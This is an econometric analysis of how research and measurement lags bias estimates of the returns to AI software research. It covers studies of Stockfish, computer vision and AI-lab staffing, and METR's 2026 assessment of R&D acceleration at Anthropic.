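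Misdating research effort could make it look irrelevant when it isn't. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort had no effect on US productivity between 1948 and 2014 (p = 0.13), and they suggest that the measure of effort may be wrong. Wrong timing is another possible reason, because their model allows no delay. But their central estimate of λ wasn't small (1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8). The main problem was probably that productivity and effort moved too closely together to give a precise estimate.

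### Adding the level of efficiency

The full law also contains the difficulty term A^(−β), so Erdil and colleagues describe a regression with two explanatory variables:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error

Misdating effort changes the estimate of β as well as that of λ, so r does not always come out too low. This happens because efficiency today depends on past effort. When the regression contains effort from the wrong year, log A partly stands in for the missing effort from the right year.

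To see how, write a_t for the deviation of log A from its trend, and predict the missing effort as well as possible from the two variables that the regression does contain:

i_(t−k) = π_A a_t + π_I i_t + remainder

Substituting this into the law gives an estimated λ of λπ_I and an estimated β of β − λπ_A. Their ratio is

estimated r = r × π_I / (1 − rπ_A)

π_I is usually below 1, which pushes the estimate down. But π_A is usually positive, because high past effort leads to high efficiency today. That makes the estimated β too small and pushes r up.

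The balance depends on why efficiency departs from its trend. The table gives results for a very large sample (own calculation), with "luck" meaning discoveries and setbacks unrelated to effort. The calculation assumes small departures from steady growth of 0.86 log points a year and true values of λ = β = 0.5. It also assumes that the autocorrelation of effort is 0.6 after one year and falls by the same proportion each year after that, and that the analyst ignores a one-year lag.

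| Share of efficiency's variance due to luck | Estimated λ | Estimated β | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Almost 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If past effort explains every departure from the trend, log A is a good substitute for the missing effort, and the estimate of r is the true value divided by 0.6. If luck explains almost all of the departures, log A contains little information about past effort. The estimated β is then correct, the estimated λ shrinks as in the simpler regression, and the estimate of r is 0.6 times the true value. With 25% luck, the errors nearly cancel, but only by accident, since the estimates of λ and β are both less than half the true values.

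The same one-year mistake can therefore put the estimate of r well above or well below the threshold for acceleration. An analyst can't correct the error with a standard adjustment, because its direction depends on the share of luck, which is also unknown.

The table also assumes that luck doesn't influence later effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that developers may work harder on a problem when it looks promising. If a company has a lucky year and hires more people within months, a regression on same-year effort will wrongly attribute the earlier gains to the new staff. Using effort from before the gains reduces this error, but some of it remains if managers can foresee which problems are about to become easier.

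### Growth rates from different periods

An analyst can make the same mistake without running a regression. Data on AI are so scarce that analysts often estimate r by taking efficiency growth from one study and effort growth from another, and the two may cover different years.

In the example of the jump, suppose one study measured efficiency growth in the year before the jump and another measured effort growth in the year after it. Their ratio is 0.20/0.86, or 0.23, the same result as ignoring a one-year lag. Reversing the periods overestimates the return. Without a lag, efficiency growth eight years after the jump is 0.78, and dividing it by the old effort growth of 0.20 gives 3.9 (own calculation).

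Tadepalli acknowledges "a mismatched ratio" of this kind. The estimate of staff growth covers mostly the period since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

However, effort data that begin earlier than the efficiency data may be a better match than data from the same dates. If the total lag is one year, those efficiency data should be compared with effort from April 2023 to November 2024. Using earlier effort data would not remove the error from slow adjustment. An average that goes back to 2022 also includes effort from before the matching period, and the size of the resulting error depends on whether staff growth changed in the meantime.

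### Shifting the effort series

The most direct remedy is to pair efficiency at time t with effort at time t − k, where k is the analyst's estimate of L + M. This removes the timing error if k is right and the lag is fixed. The method needs effort data that begin k years before the efficiency data, which can be hard to find for young companies.

Dividing growth rates can still give the wrong return after the series is shifted. In the example with a one-year lag, effort growth three years after the jump was 0.86, the same as a year earlier, so the ratio is 0.42 with or without the shift. The analyst has to fit the whole law, which allows for slow adjustment, to the shifted series instead of using the shortcut for steady growth.

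An analyst who slides the curve of effort growth forward until it matches the curve of efficiency growth may choose the wrong lag. Near steady growth of 0.86, efficiency growth trails a small change in effort growth by 1/(λg), or 2.3 years, even if research takes effect immediately. With a true lag of one year, the best match would be at roughly three years (own calculation). The analyst would then count the adjustment time as part of the research lag.

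### Trying a range of lags

Since nobody knows the total lag, an analyst can repeat the estimate with several assumed lags. The next table shows the results for the jump when the true lag is one year and the true r is 1 (own calculation). The estimates use the formula that corrects for slow adjustment, with λ assumed to be known.

| Assumed lag | Estimate six months after the jump | Estimate 18 months after the jump |
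|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| One year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two years | 1.00 | −0.55 |

Only the correct lag gives the same sensible answer at both dates. If the assumed lag is too long, efficiency growth seems to speed up 18 months after the jump without any increase in effort. The formula can fit this only with a negative β, which would mean that progress gets easier as it goes on.

Real data would make this test much harder. At 18 months, the growth rate of efficiency is rising by about 31% a year. If the analyst measured that figure as 21%, the estimate with the correct lag would be 0.54 instead of 1, and if they measured it as 41%, the estimate would be 6.7 (own calculation). Few datasets could measure this change precisely enough to avoid such errors.

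Trying a range of lags is useful even when it can't identify the right one. If r stays on the same side of 1 for every plausible lag, the conclusion doesn't depend on the timing. If r crosses 1 within the range, the analyst should report both results instead of averaging them, because they imply opposite forecasts. The prior from dated AI methods is a starting point for the range.

### Forward averages

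Another approach compares effort in one year with average growth over several later years. Bloom and colleagues did this for crops with a five-year window, which Alston and Pardey interpret as implicitly allowing for a short research lag.

A forward average reduces the error from not knowing the lag, but it distorts the estimate even when the window includes the right year. The table shows the fraction of the true λ that a regression on effort alone recovers with same-year effort and with a forward average over years one to five (own calculation). It assumes that the autocorrelation of effort is 0.6 after one year and falls by the same proportion each year after that.

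| True lag | Same-year comparison | Five-year forward average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 2 years | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 years | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 years | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 years | 0.08 | 0.46 |

For a one-year lag, a five-year forward average distorts the estimated return more than ignoring the lag does, because four of its five years are the wrong ones. For longer lags, it is much better than ignoring the lag. A five-year window therefore suits industries where the lag is several years and very uncertain. If AI methods mostly take effect within about two years, a shorter window would distort the estimate less.

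Forward averages also exclude the most recent data on research effort. With a five-year window and figures up to 2026, an analyst could use effort only up to 2021, which would leave out the years since ChatGPT's release. Successive averages also overlap, each sharing four of its five years with the next. Twenty of them cover only 24 years, fewer than five separate five-year periods, so ordinary standard errors would make the result look much more certain than it is.

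### Choosing the lag by fit

Trying every lag and keeping the one that fits best works when research effort changes suddenly and the data are plentiful. When the series is short and smooth, the best-fitting lag depends on small random variations in the data.

Suppose an analyst tests 13 quarterly lags, from zero to three years, when effort has no effect on efficiency. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 49% (own calculation). Neighboring lags give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Even when effort does matter, picking the best-fitting lag tends to exaggerate its effect, and the reported standard error is not adjusted for the search.

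An unknown lag is also another parameter to estimate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating the law's three parameters requires at least four observations of efficiency, even with no noise. Adding the lag raises the minimum to five, and noisy real-world data require many more.

Choosing the lag on the early part of the record and testing it on the rest helps guard against overfitting. Erdil and colleagues did something similar for Stockfish, though they were testing whether effort mattered at all. They fitted the law to the first 80% of 255 efficiency measurements and compared its predictions for the rest with those of a model that ignored effort. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the law as under the other model (own calculation from their figures), which they describe as only a slight advantage. They also had to choose the dividing date so that the early part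 included a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. If 255 measurements are barely enough to show that effort matters, a dozen or so AI models are unlikely to be enough to show whether it takes effect after six months or two years.

More data may not settle the timing either, if different outcome measures give different answers. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, used records of American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003 to estimate how fast research loses its value. The rate was close to zero or even negative when she inferred it from the firms' production, but 20% to 40% a year when she inferred it from their stock-market value. Depreciation isn't the same as a delay, but both determine how much weight past research gets, and an analyst who had tried only one method would not have seen the conflict. An analyst of AI can run a similar check by estimating the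 lag separately from pretraining loss and from benchmark scores. The two estimates may differ because their measurement lags differ, but if the gap is larger than release and testing dates can explain, at least one estimate probably reflects something other than the delay in research.

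## What published estimates for AI assume about timing

Published estimates of the return to research, r, in software run from about 0.8 to 4, and many of their ranges include the threshold of 1. Most pair research effort with efficiency gains from roughly the same years, and some pair it with gains from much earlier. How much this timing affects an estimate depends on what the analysts count as effort and how many years their data cover.

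### The estimates side by side

The table includes two papers from Forethought, a research institute. The first, from March 2025, is about whether automated AI research would accelerate. The second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from August 2025, simulates how fast progress would become. The table also includes *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize. Their results appear here as Tadepalli reports them, without dates or lags.

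| Estimate | r (range) | Research effort | Efficiency | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Tests per day, from 2013 | Stockfish's playing strength, from 2013 | None |
| Same, computer vision | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | Authors of papers, 2012–2022 | Training compute, 2012–2022 | None |
| Same, reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | Authors of papers, 2015–2019 | Training data needed, 2015–2019 | None |
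| Same, logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | Authors of papers, 1997–2018 | Speed of solvers, 1997–2018 | None |
| Same, linear programming | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | Authors of papers, 1998–2018 | Speed of solvers, 1998–2018 | None |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with a fixed stock of chips | Mostly the series above; also US programmers and degrees, 1970–2014 | Mostly the series above; also algorithms in general, over several decades | None in the estimates of r |
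| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Computer vision, adjusted | Computer vision, adjusted | None in the basic equation |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | – | – | – |
| Same, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | – | – | – |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Staff at leading AI companies, since late 2022 | Four studies, 2012–2025 | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1, a rough value | Staff and compute, weighted by spending | Training compute for a fixed performance | None in the basic model |

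The ranges aren't directly comparable. Tadepalli's is a 95% interval from a simulation. The chess range from Erdil and colleagues is also a 95% interval, which Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error. Their other four ranges are 90% intervals, and Forethought's ranges depend partly on judgment.

The rows are also less independent than they look, because both Forethought papers rely heavily on Erdil and colleagues' estimates. The March paper raises those estimates because they leave out post-training and new capabilities, each of which might double r, then lowers the result to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The August paper adjusts the same kind of evidence for limits on compute and for AI becoming smarter. None of these adjustments concerns timing. Both papers discuss the time needed to train new models, but as something that could slow a future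 feedback loop, not as a delay in the historical data.

A modest timing error could change the August paper's main conclusion. Forethought treats r as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. If correcting the timing lowered every value of r by 20%, that share would fall to 48% (own calculation).

Timing affects Cunningham and colleagues' estimate through the value they assume for r. They compare a model's capabilities with the productivity gain that engineers get from using it, a step with no production lag because the engineers already have the model. They assumed an r of 1 and found the feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress. With an r above about 1.6, the same data would put the loop over the threshold for acceleration (own calculation), and most of the ranges in the table include that value.

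### How the chess study works

Stockfish has the best data of any case in the table, so Epoch AI gives it more weight than the other software fields. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a public platform that uses many computers to play games between the current program and a version with the change. They adopt changes that do well enough. Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests completed each day to measure research effort.

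The efficiency measure is based on the Elo rating of the chess program Stockfish, a score for playing strength. More computing time also improves a chess program's play, so a rise in rating can be converted into the extra computing time that would have produced it. A gain of E rating points is treated as multiplying efficiency by e^(E/143), so a gain of 99 points doubles it (own calculation). The data contain 255 efficiency measurements, or about one every two weeks.

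Erdil and colleagues then fit the law of progress in three steps:

1. They solve the law for the gain between two dates. A^β rises by an amount proportional to the sum of I^λ over the days in between.
2. They add random variation that allows occasional large jumps upward, because Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020.
3. They find the values of λ, β and the random terms that make the observed measurements most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

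The best fit has λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r is 0.825. Repeating the fit on 100 artificial datasets gave a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1 (own calculation), so the study doesn't rule out a return above 1. The data give some evidence that effort matters, since a test of the hypothesis that λ is zero gives p = 0.004.

The simple ratio of growth rates is 2.4. The full fit is more reliable because it also uses the rises and falls in testing.

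In the first step, Erdil and colleagues sum over the tests completed between the two measurements, which amounts to a lag of zero. With a lag of L days, the sum would run over tests completed L days earlier.

### Why chess lags look short

A lag of almost zero is reasonable for most changes to Stockfish. A typical change is a small piece of code that developers can add soon after it passes its tests, without waiting for a frontier training run or a product launch. If the lag is two weeks and testing grows 23% a year, ignoring the lag misstates effort by less than 1% on average. With a two-year lag, the correct effort figure would be 37% lower than the one in the data (own calculation).

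The lag also looks short because the study records effort only when a test finishes, and testing is one of the last steps in developing a change. The programmer had the idea and wrote the code earlier. If an AI company dated its research by the final test before a training run, it would also find a much shorter production lag than if it counted hours of work.

The jump in 2020 came from NNUE, a new way of scoring positions. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish used to calculate those scores with rules that its developers had written and tuned. NNUE replaces the rules with a small neural network, designed so that the program can update its calculation after each move with little computation instead of starting again. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish adopted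 it about two years later, in August 2020.

The effort data miss most of this delay. Fishtest recorded the tests that Stockfish's developers ran in 2020, but not the earlier work by shogi programmers. An analyst with only these data would see a large gain arrive at the same time as the tests of it. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of effort can leave out useful research from neighboring fields. Similarly, when an AI company adopts a method from a competitor's paper, a count of the company's own staff leaves out the competitor's research.

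NNUE alone doesn't explain why the two methods give such different results. If it doubled Stockfish's efficiency, removing that doubling from a decade of growth would lower the simple ratio from 2.4 to about 2 (own calculation), still far above 0.83. The maximum-likelihood fit is less sensitive to the jump because it allows for sudden large gains that happen by chance.

The jump could still affect the fitted value of β. Under the fitted law, a doubling of efficiency makes later progress 28% slower for the same effort (own calculation). But the neural network may also have given developers new improvements to find. If so, progress after 2020 would have been faster than the law predicts, and the fitted β would be too small and r too large.

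### Counting the authors of papers

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate of efficiency for computer vision and for each of the three other fields. They combined this rate with a broad prior for λ and β and with the number of people who had published relevant papers. With so little data, the estimates stay close to the simple ratio of growth rates. For computer vision, the median estimate is 1.44 and the ratio is 1.45. The estimates therefore depend on growth having been fairly steady, which can't be checked from a single average rate.

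Counting paper authors measures research effort with a delay, because a researcher who does the work in 2016 and publishes in 2017 is counted in 2017. In computer vision, though, the efficiency data also include the delay before publication, because a more efficient network usually enters them when its paper comes out. The remaining lag between the two series is the time researchers need to build on one another's papers.

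Timing errors matter less because the data cover a long period. The published ratio implies that the number of authors in computer vision grew by 0.64 log points, or 1.9-fold, a year between 2012 and 2022. Allowing for a one-year lag would shift the period to 2011 to 2021, adding one year at the start and dropping one at the end. For r to fall to 1, the growth factor for the number of authors would have to be 18 times as large in the added year as in the dropped one (own calculation). That would be extreme, though it is possible in a field as new as deep learning was in 2011, when a small group could multiply quickly.

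Forethought also makes a comparison for algorithms in general, which covers an even longer period. Half of the algorithm families in one survey improved by more than 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs rose 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. Forethought summarizes this as growth of about 7% a year and divides 28 by 7 to get an r of 4. The series differ in timing because students earn their degrees before they do most of their research, but over 44 years the choice of series makes only a moderate difference. In log points, jobs give an r of 4.4 and bachelor's degrees give 3.4 (own calculation). Forethought calls the assumptions behind this estimate questionable and treats the result with particular caution.

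### How fast AI research staff has grown

Estimates based on AI companies cover much shorter periods. Tadepalli uses two measures of staff growth at leading AI companies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year, according to Ho and Whitfill, and staff at AI companies in Epoch AI's data have grown by about 140% a year. The average is 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold annual growth.

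The next table shows what r would be if Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, 0.92, were divided by other measures of effort. All but the last of these measures come from his paper, and the last is the rate implied by Erdil and colleagues' ratio. The values of r are this report's own calculations.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year, log points | r |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, since November 2022 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
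| Staff at leading AI companies, since ChatGPT | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Software researchers, inferred from an economic model | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff and experiment compute, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Authors in computer vision, 2012–2022 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

The value of r ranges from 0.80 to 4.4 depending on the measure used. A broad count of people in the sector grows slowly because it includes many who don't work on the most advanced models. Including compute makes the measure grow faster, because experiment compute makes up about two thirds of research spending in this calculation and grows 3.7-fold a year, much faster than staff.

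The OpenAI figure is also in some doubt. Tadepalli gives it as 2.3-fold a year in one place but describes the same staff counts as "almost doubling" in another, which would be at most 0.69 log points. Averaging 0.69 with the figure of 0.88 for AI companies would raise r from 1.07 to 1.17 (own calculation).

A headcount dates effort to when people are on the payroll, which is earlier than the date of a final test or a paper. The production lag behind Tadepalli's estimate is therefore probably longer than the lags in chess or computer vision. New employees also need time to become productive, which lengthens the lag further.

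### The years behind Tadepalli's estimate

Tadepalli calculates r as 0.92/0.86. The growth of efficiency, 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Efficiency estimate | Years | Growth per year, log points | Weight | r from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model with a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | April 2024 – November 2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
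| Training compute for language models | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

The last column shows each growth rate divided by 0.86 (own calculation). The first source gets half the weight because it measures the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Its estimate comes from the prices of a small number of open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware. Tadepalli adds the other three because each covers about a decade and measures compute directly.

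Those three sources mostly describe progress before the hiring boom, but the calculation divides that progress by staff growth during the boom. This is the reverse of a production lag, since most of the gains came before the effort they are divided by. A fairer calculation would compare the progress in each source with effort from the same period.

Counting authors in computer vision is a rough way to do that. If effort grew by 0.64 log points a year over the period covered by the three older sources and by 0.86 over the period covered by the newest, the weighted average of the four ratios is 1.20 instead of 1.07 (own calculation). Computer vision authors are an imperfect stand-in for language model researchers, but the counts cover approximately the right years.

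### Moving effort back one or two years

To allow for a lag, an analyst would pair the newest efficiency data with earlier staff growth. The efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so a one-year lag requires headcounts from April 2023 and November 2024, and a two-year lag requires them from April 2022 and November 2023. But Tadepalli reports only the average growth rate since late 2022, and the result depends on how hiring changed within that period.

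The next table therefore uses three invented hiring paths. In each, staff grows by 0.21 log points a year before November 2022, the rate for the whole sector, and by an average of 0.86 a year over the next three years. During those three years, growth is constant in the first path, falls each year in the second (1.10, 0.86, 0.62), and rises each year in the third (0.62, 0.86, 1.10). The table uses Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 throughout (own calculation).

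| Hiring path | r with no lag | r with a one-year lag | r with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Slowing growth | 1.30 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Rising growth | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.97 |

Every result lies within Tadepalli's interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A result would fall outside it only if staff had grown by less than 44% or more than 670% a year in the earlier period (own calculation). Growth below 44% is conceivable for a two-year lag, if companies hired slowly before ChatGPT and only gradually afterward, but growth above 670% is not.

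A much smaller change is enough to move the estimate across 1. The estimate falls below 1 if staff grew by more than 0.92 log points (about 151%) a year, and the average is already 136%. A one-year lag moves r from 1.30 to 0.97 if hiring slowed after 2023, and from 0.91 to 1.19 if it sped up. So a one-year lag can change the conclusion in either direction, even when average staff growth stays the same.

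Moving the central estimate of efficiency returns across 1 changes the probability of acceleration only gradually, because the other uncertainties are large. In Tadepalli's simulations, returns exceed 1 in 56% of cases. If the spread stays the same, that share would be 47% with a central estimate of 0.97, 66% with 1.20 and 82% with 1.49 (own calculation).

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. He estimates the return for this second condition at 3.45, again dividing by staff growth. That return would fall below 1 only if staff had grown about 19-fold a year (own calculation), so a timing error is much less likely to matter for this condition. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations.

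The published interval doesn't include uncertainty about timing. Tadepalli varies the growth of effort between 0.64 and 1.15, but the upper limit comes from counting experiment compute and the lower limit mirrors it. He also assumes steady growth, although AI companies may have sharply increased their hiring after ChatGPT. After such an increase, efficiency growth takes years to catch up, even with no lag between research and efficiency gains.

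That slow adjustment could matter more than the lag. Suppose λ is 0.5 and staff growth, after a long steady period, doubled from 0.43 to 0.86 log points a year in November 2022. The newest efficiency data alone give a ratio of 1.36, but the true r would be 1.9 without a lag and 2.2 with a one-year lag (own calculation). Both values are within the published interval, but near its upper end.

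## Dating the cause of a change in trend

Uncertainty about lags also makes it hard to say why progress sped up. If a cause starts at date s and takes effect after a lag L, the trend should break at about s + L. An analyst who sees a break has to subtract an assumed lag to date the cause, so different assumptions can lead to different explanations. For a break in October 2025, a three-month lag puts the cause in July 2025, while a 15-month lag puts it in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. With data from outside the company, the analyst also has to subtract the measurement lag M.

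### Candidate causes and their dates

The main possible causes of the speed-ups of 2024 to 2026 are reasoning training, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), more compute and more staff. The table shows when each would change the trend if the lag were three months, about the length of a large training run, or 15 months, the median of the prior built earlier from nine dated methods (own calculation).

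| Cause | Start | Break with a 3-month lag | Break with a 15-month lag | Break to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training at OpenAI | Mid-2023, first convincing results | October 2023 | October 2024 | OpenAI's benchmark scores, mid-to-late 2024 |
| Reasoning training at Anthropic | September 2024, if the release of o1-preview prompted it | December 2024 | December 2025 | Anthropic's benchmark scores, late 2025 |
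| Coding agents at Anthropic | November 2025, when code output per person was 2.5 times its old level | February 2026 | February 2027 | Anthropic's benchmark scores, late 2025 |
| Coding agents at OpenAI | January 2026, start of a 100-fold rise in use | April 2026 | April 2027 | OpenAI's pretraining loss, February 2026 |
| Larger training runs at OpenAI | About December 2025 | March 2026 | Does not apply | OpenAI's pretraining loss, February 2026 |
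| Faster hiring at leading companies | November 2022 | February 2023 | February 2024 | Any of these |

With the long lag, the timing of reasoning training fits the breaks at both companies. Coding agents came too late to explain either break, even with the short lag. The start dates are rough because Anthropic hasn't said when it began work on reasoning, and its staff used weaker coding agents before November 2025. Extra compute has no long lag because a larger run needs no new method and takes effect as soon as the model is ready.

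Hiring is a poor explanation for a sharp break because, in the earlier example, efficiency growth rises only gradually after effort growth jumps. An analyst who fitted two connected straight lines to three years of data on each side of the jump would date the break about a year too late, even if research took effect immediately (own calculation).

A sudden rise in the level of effort produces a sharp break if every method has the same lag. The spread of lags in the prior blurs the break, because only 40% of the effect arrives within a year. A company can make the break sharp again by saving its new methods for one large training run. The break then comes when that model is finished, regardless of when the research took place.

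A fitted line can also show a break where the underlying trend did not change. In its analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI therefore compares a line with one break against a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several smooth curves. Its break-detection procedure accepts a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters.

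### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

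METR's public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but Bot Mutiny reports that it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Including internal models raises the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.7 from before METR added them.

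METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before (own calculation). METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So in its view, the acceleration may have begun for mixed reasons and continued mainly because of AI.

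Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's favored explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor", as the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*.

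Anthropic's safety policy takes the cause of faster progress into account. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

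### Cotra's reading and the code data

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She accepts that AI is the main reason for the current pace and works out how much it must be helping researchers:

1. Progress in capabilities comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3.
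2. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra puts the uplift needed today at around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But self-reports from late 2026 describe the help researchers were getting at the time, while the scores METR measured reflect research from months earlier. Those scores should be compared with the uplift at that earlier date.

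Anthropic's code output gives a rough history of the uplift from AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reports that the average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8-fold for an eightfold increase.

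The next table combines Kwa's formula with Cotra's first two steps, assuming compute accounts for between a third and a half of normal progress (own calculation). It leaves out the growing difficulty of research.

| Quarter of the work | Code per person | Uplift to researchers | Overall pace of progress | Visible with a 3-month lag | Visible with a 15-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.1–1.2× | Q1 2026 | Q1 2027 |
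| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.3–1.4× | Q2 2026 | Q2 2027 |
| Q2 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.3–1.5× | Q3 2026 | Q3 2027 |

With a 15-month lag, almost none of this work could have affected the scores METR examined, which end in October 2026. METR can therefore be right to attribute the change to AI only if the lag is short. A short lag is plausible for post-training, but less so for pretraining methods. Even with a three-month lag, faster coding alone explains at most about half of the extra speed in the table.

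The uplift could be larger than estimates based on code, because agents also help with analysis and planning. The median Anthropic employee in a March 2026 survey reported a fourfold gain in output, which would raise the overall pace to between 1.5 and 1.7 times the old one (own calculation). The uplift could also be smaller. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same purpose and that researchers may now produce a lot of low-value code. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5-fold.

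dprkay refitted METR's chart, with an AI model's help, to see how the timing affects the result. One version allows for a one-time jump in scores with Mythos, a larger model, and waits ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview before the trend can steepen. The new slope is then 1.69 times the old one. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. That path would fit the growth in code output better than a sudden doubling in October 2025 does, but dprkay also thinks the pattern could be noise.

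### The same innovation at two dates

After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposed a different cause. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Separating the scores by company shows that the faster progress came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models kept to their old trend. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in public data.

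According to nostalgebraist, if coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning training, the industry's best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate. Instead, each company's rate of improvement has about doubled, and only once. Nobody credited coding agents for the change in OpenAI's trend, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later and got the same benefit.

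The dates are consistent with this explanation, since the 13 months from the launch of o1-preview to October 2025 are close to the 14 months that OpenAI took from its first convincing results to that launch. The explanation would also explain why METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it contains more than a year of OpenAI's faster progress, which makes the later speed-up look smaller. Alternatively, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

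The timing of Anthropic's first reasoning model fits this account less well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's break. OpenAI's break came at about the same time as its first reasoning model. So the cause at Anthropic would have to be a later expansion of reasoning training rather than its first use. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, and those figures could settle the matter, but they aren't public. METR is confident that total training compute didn't grow faster, but Anthropic could still have expanded reasoning training by moving compute from pretraining.

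Hiring could also have contributed. According to dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mention it. One calls it the biggest factor, and the other calls it one of the two biggest.

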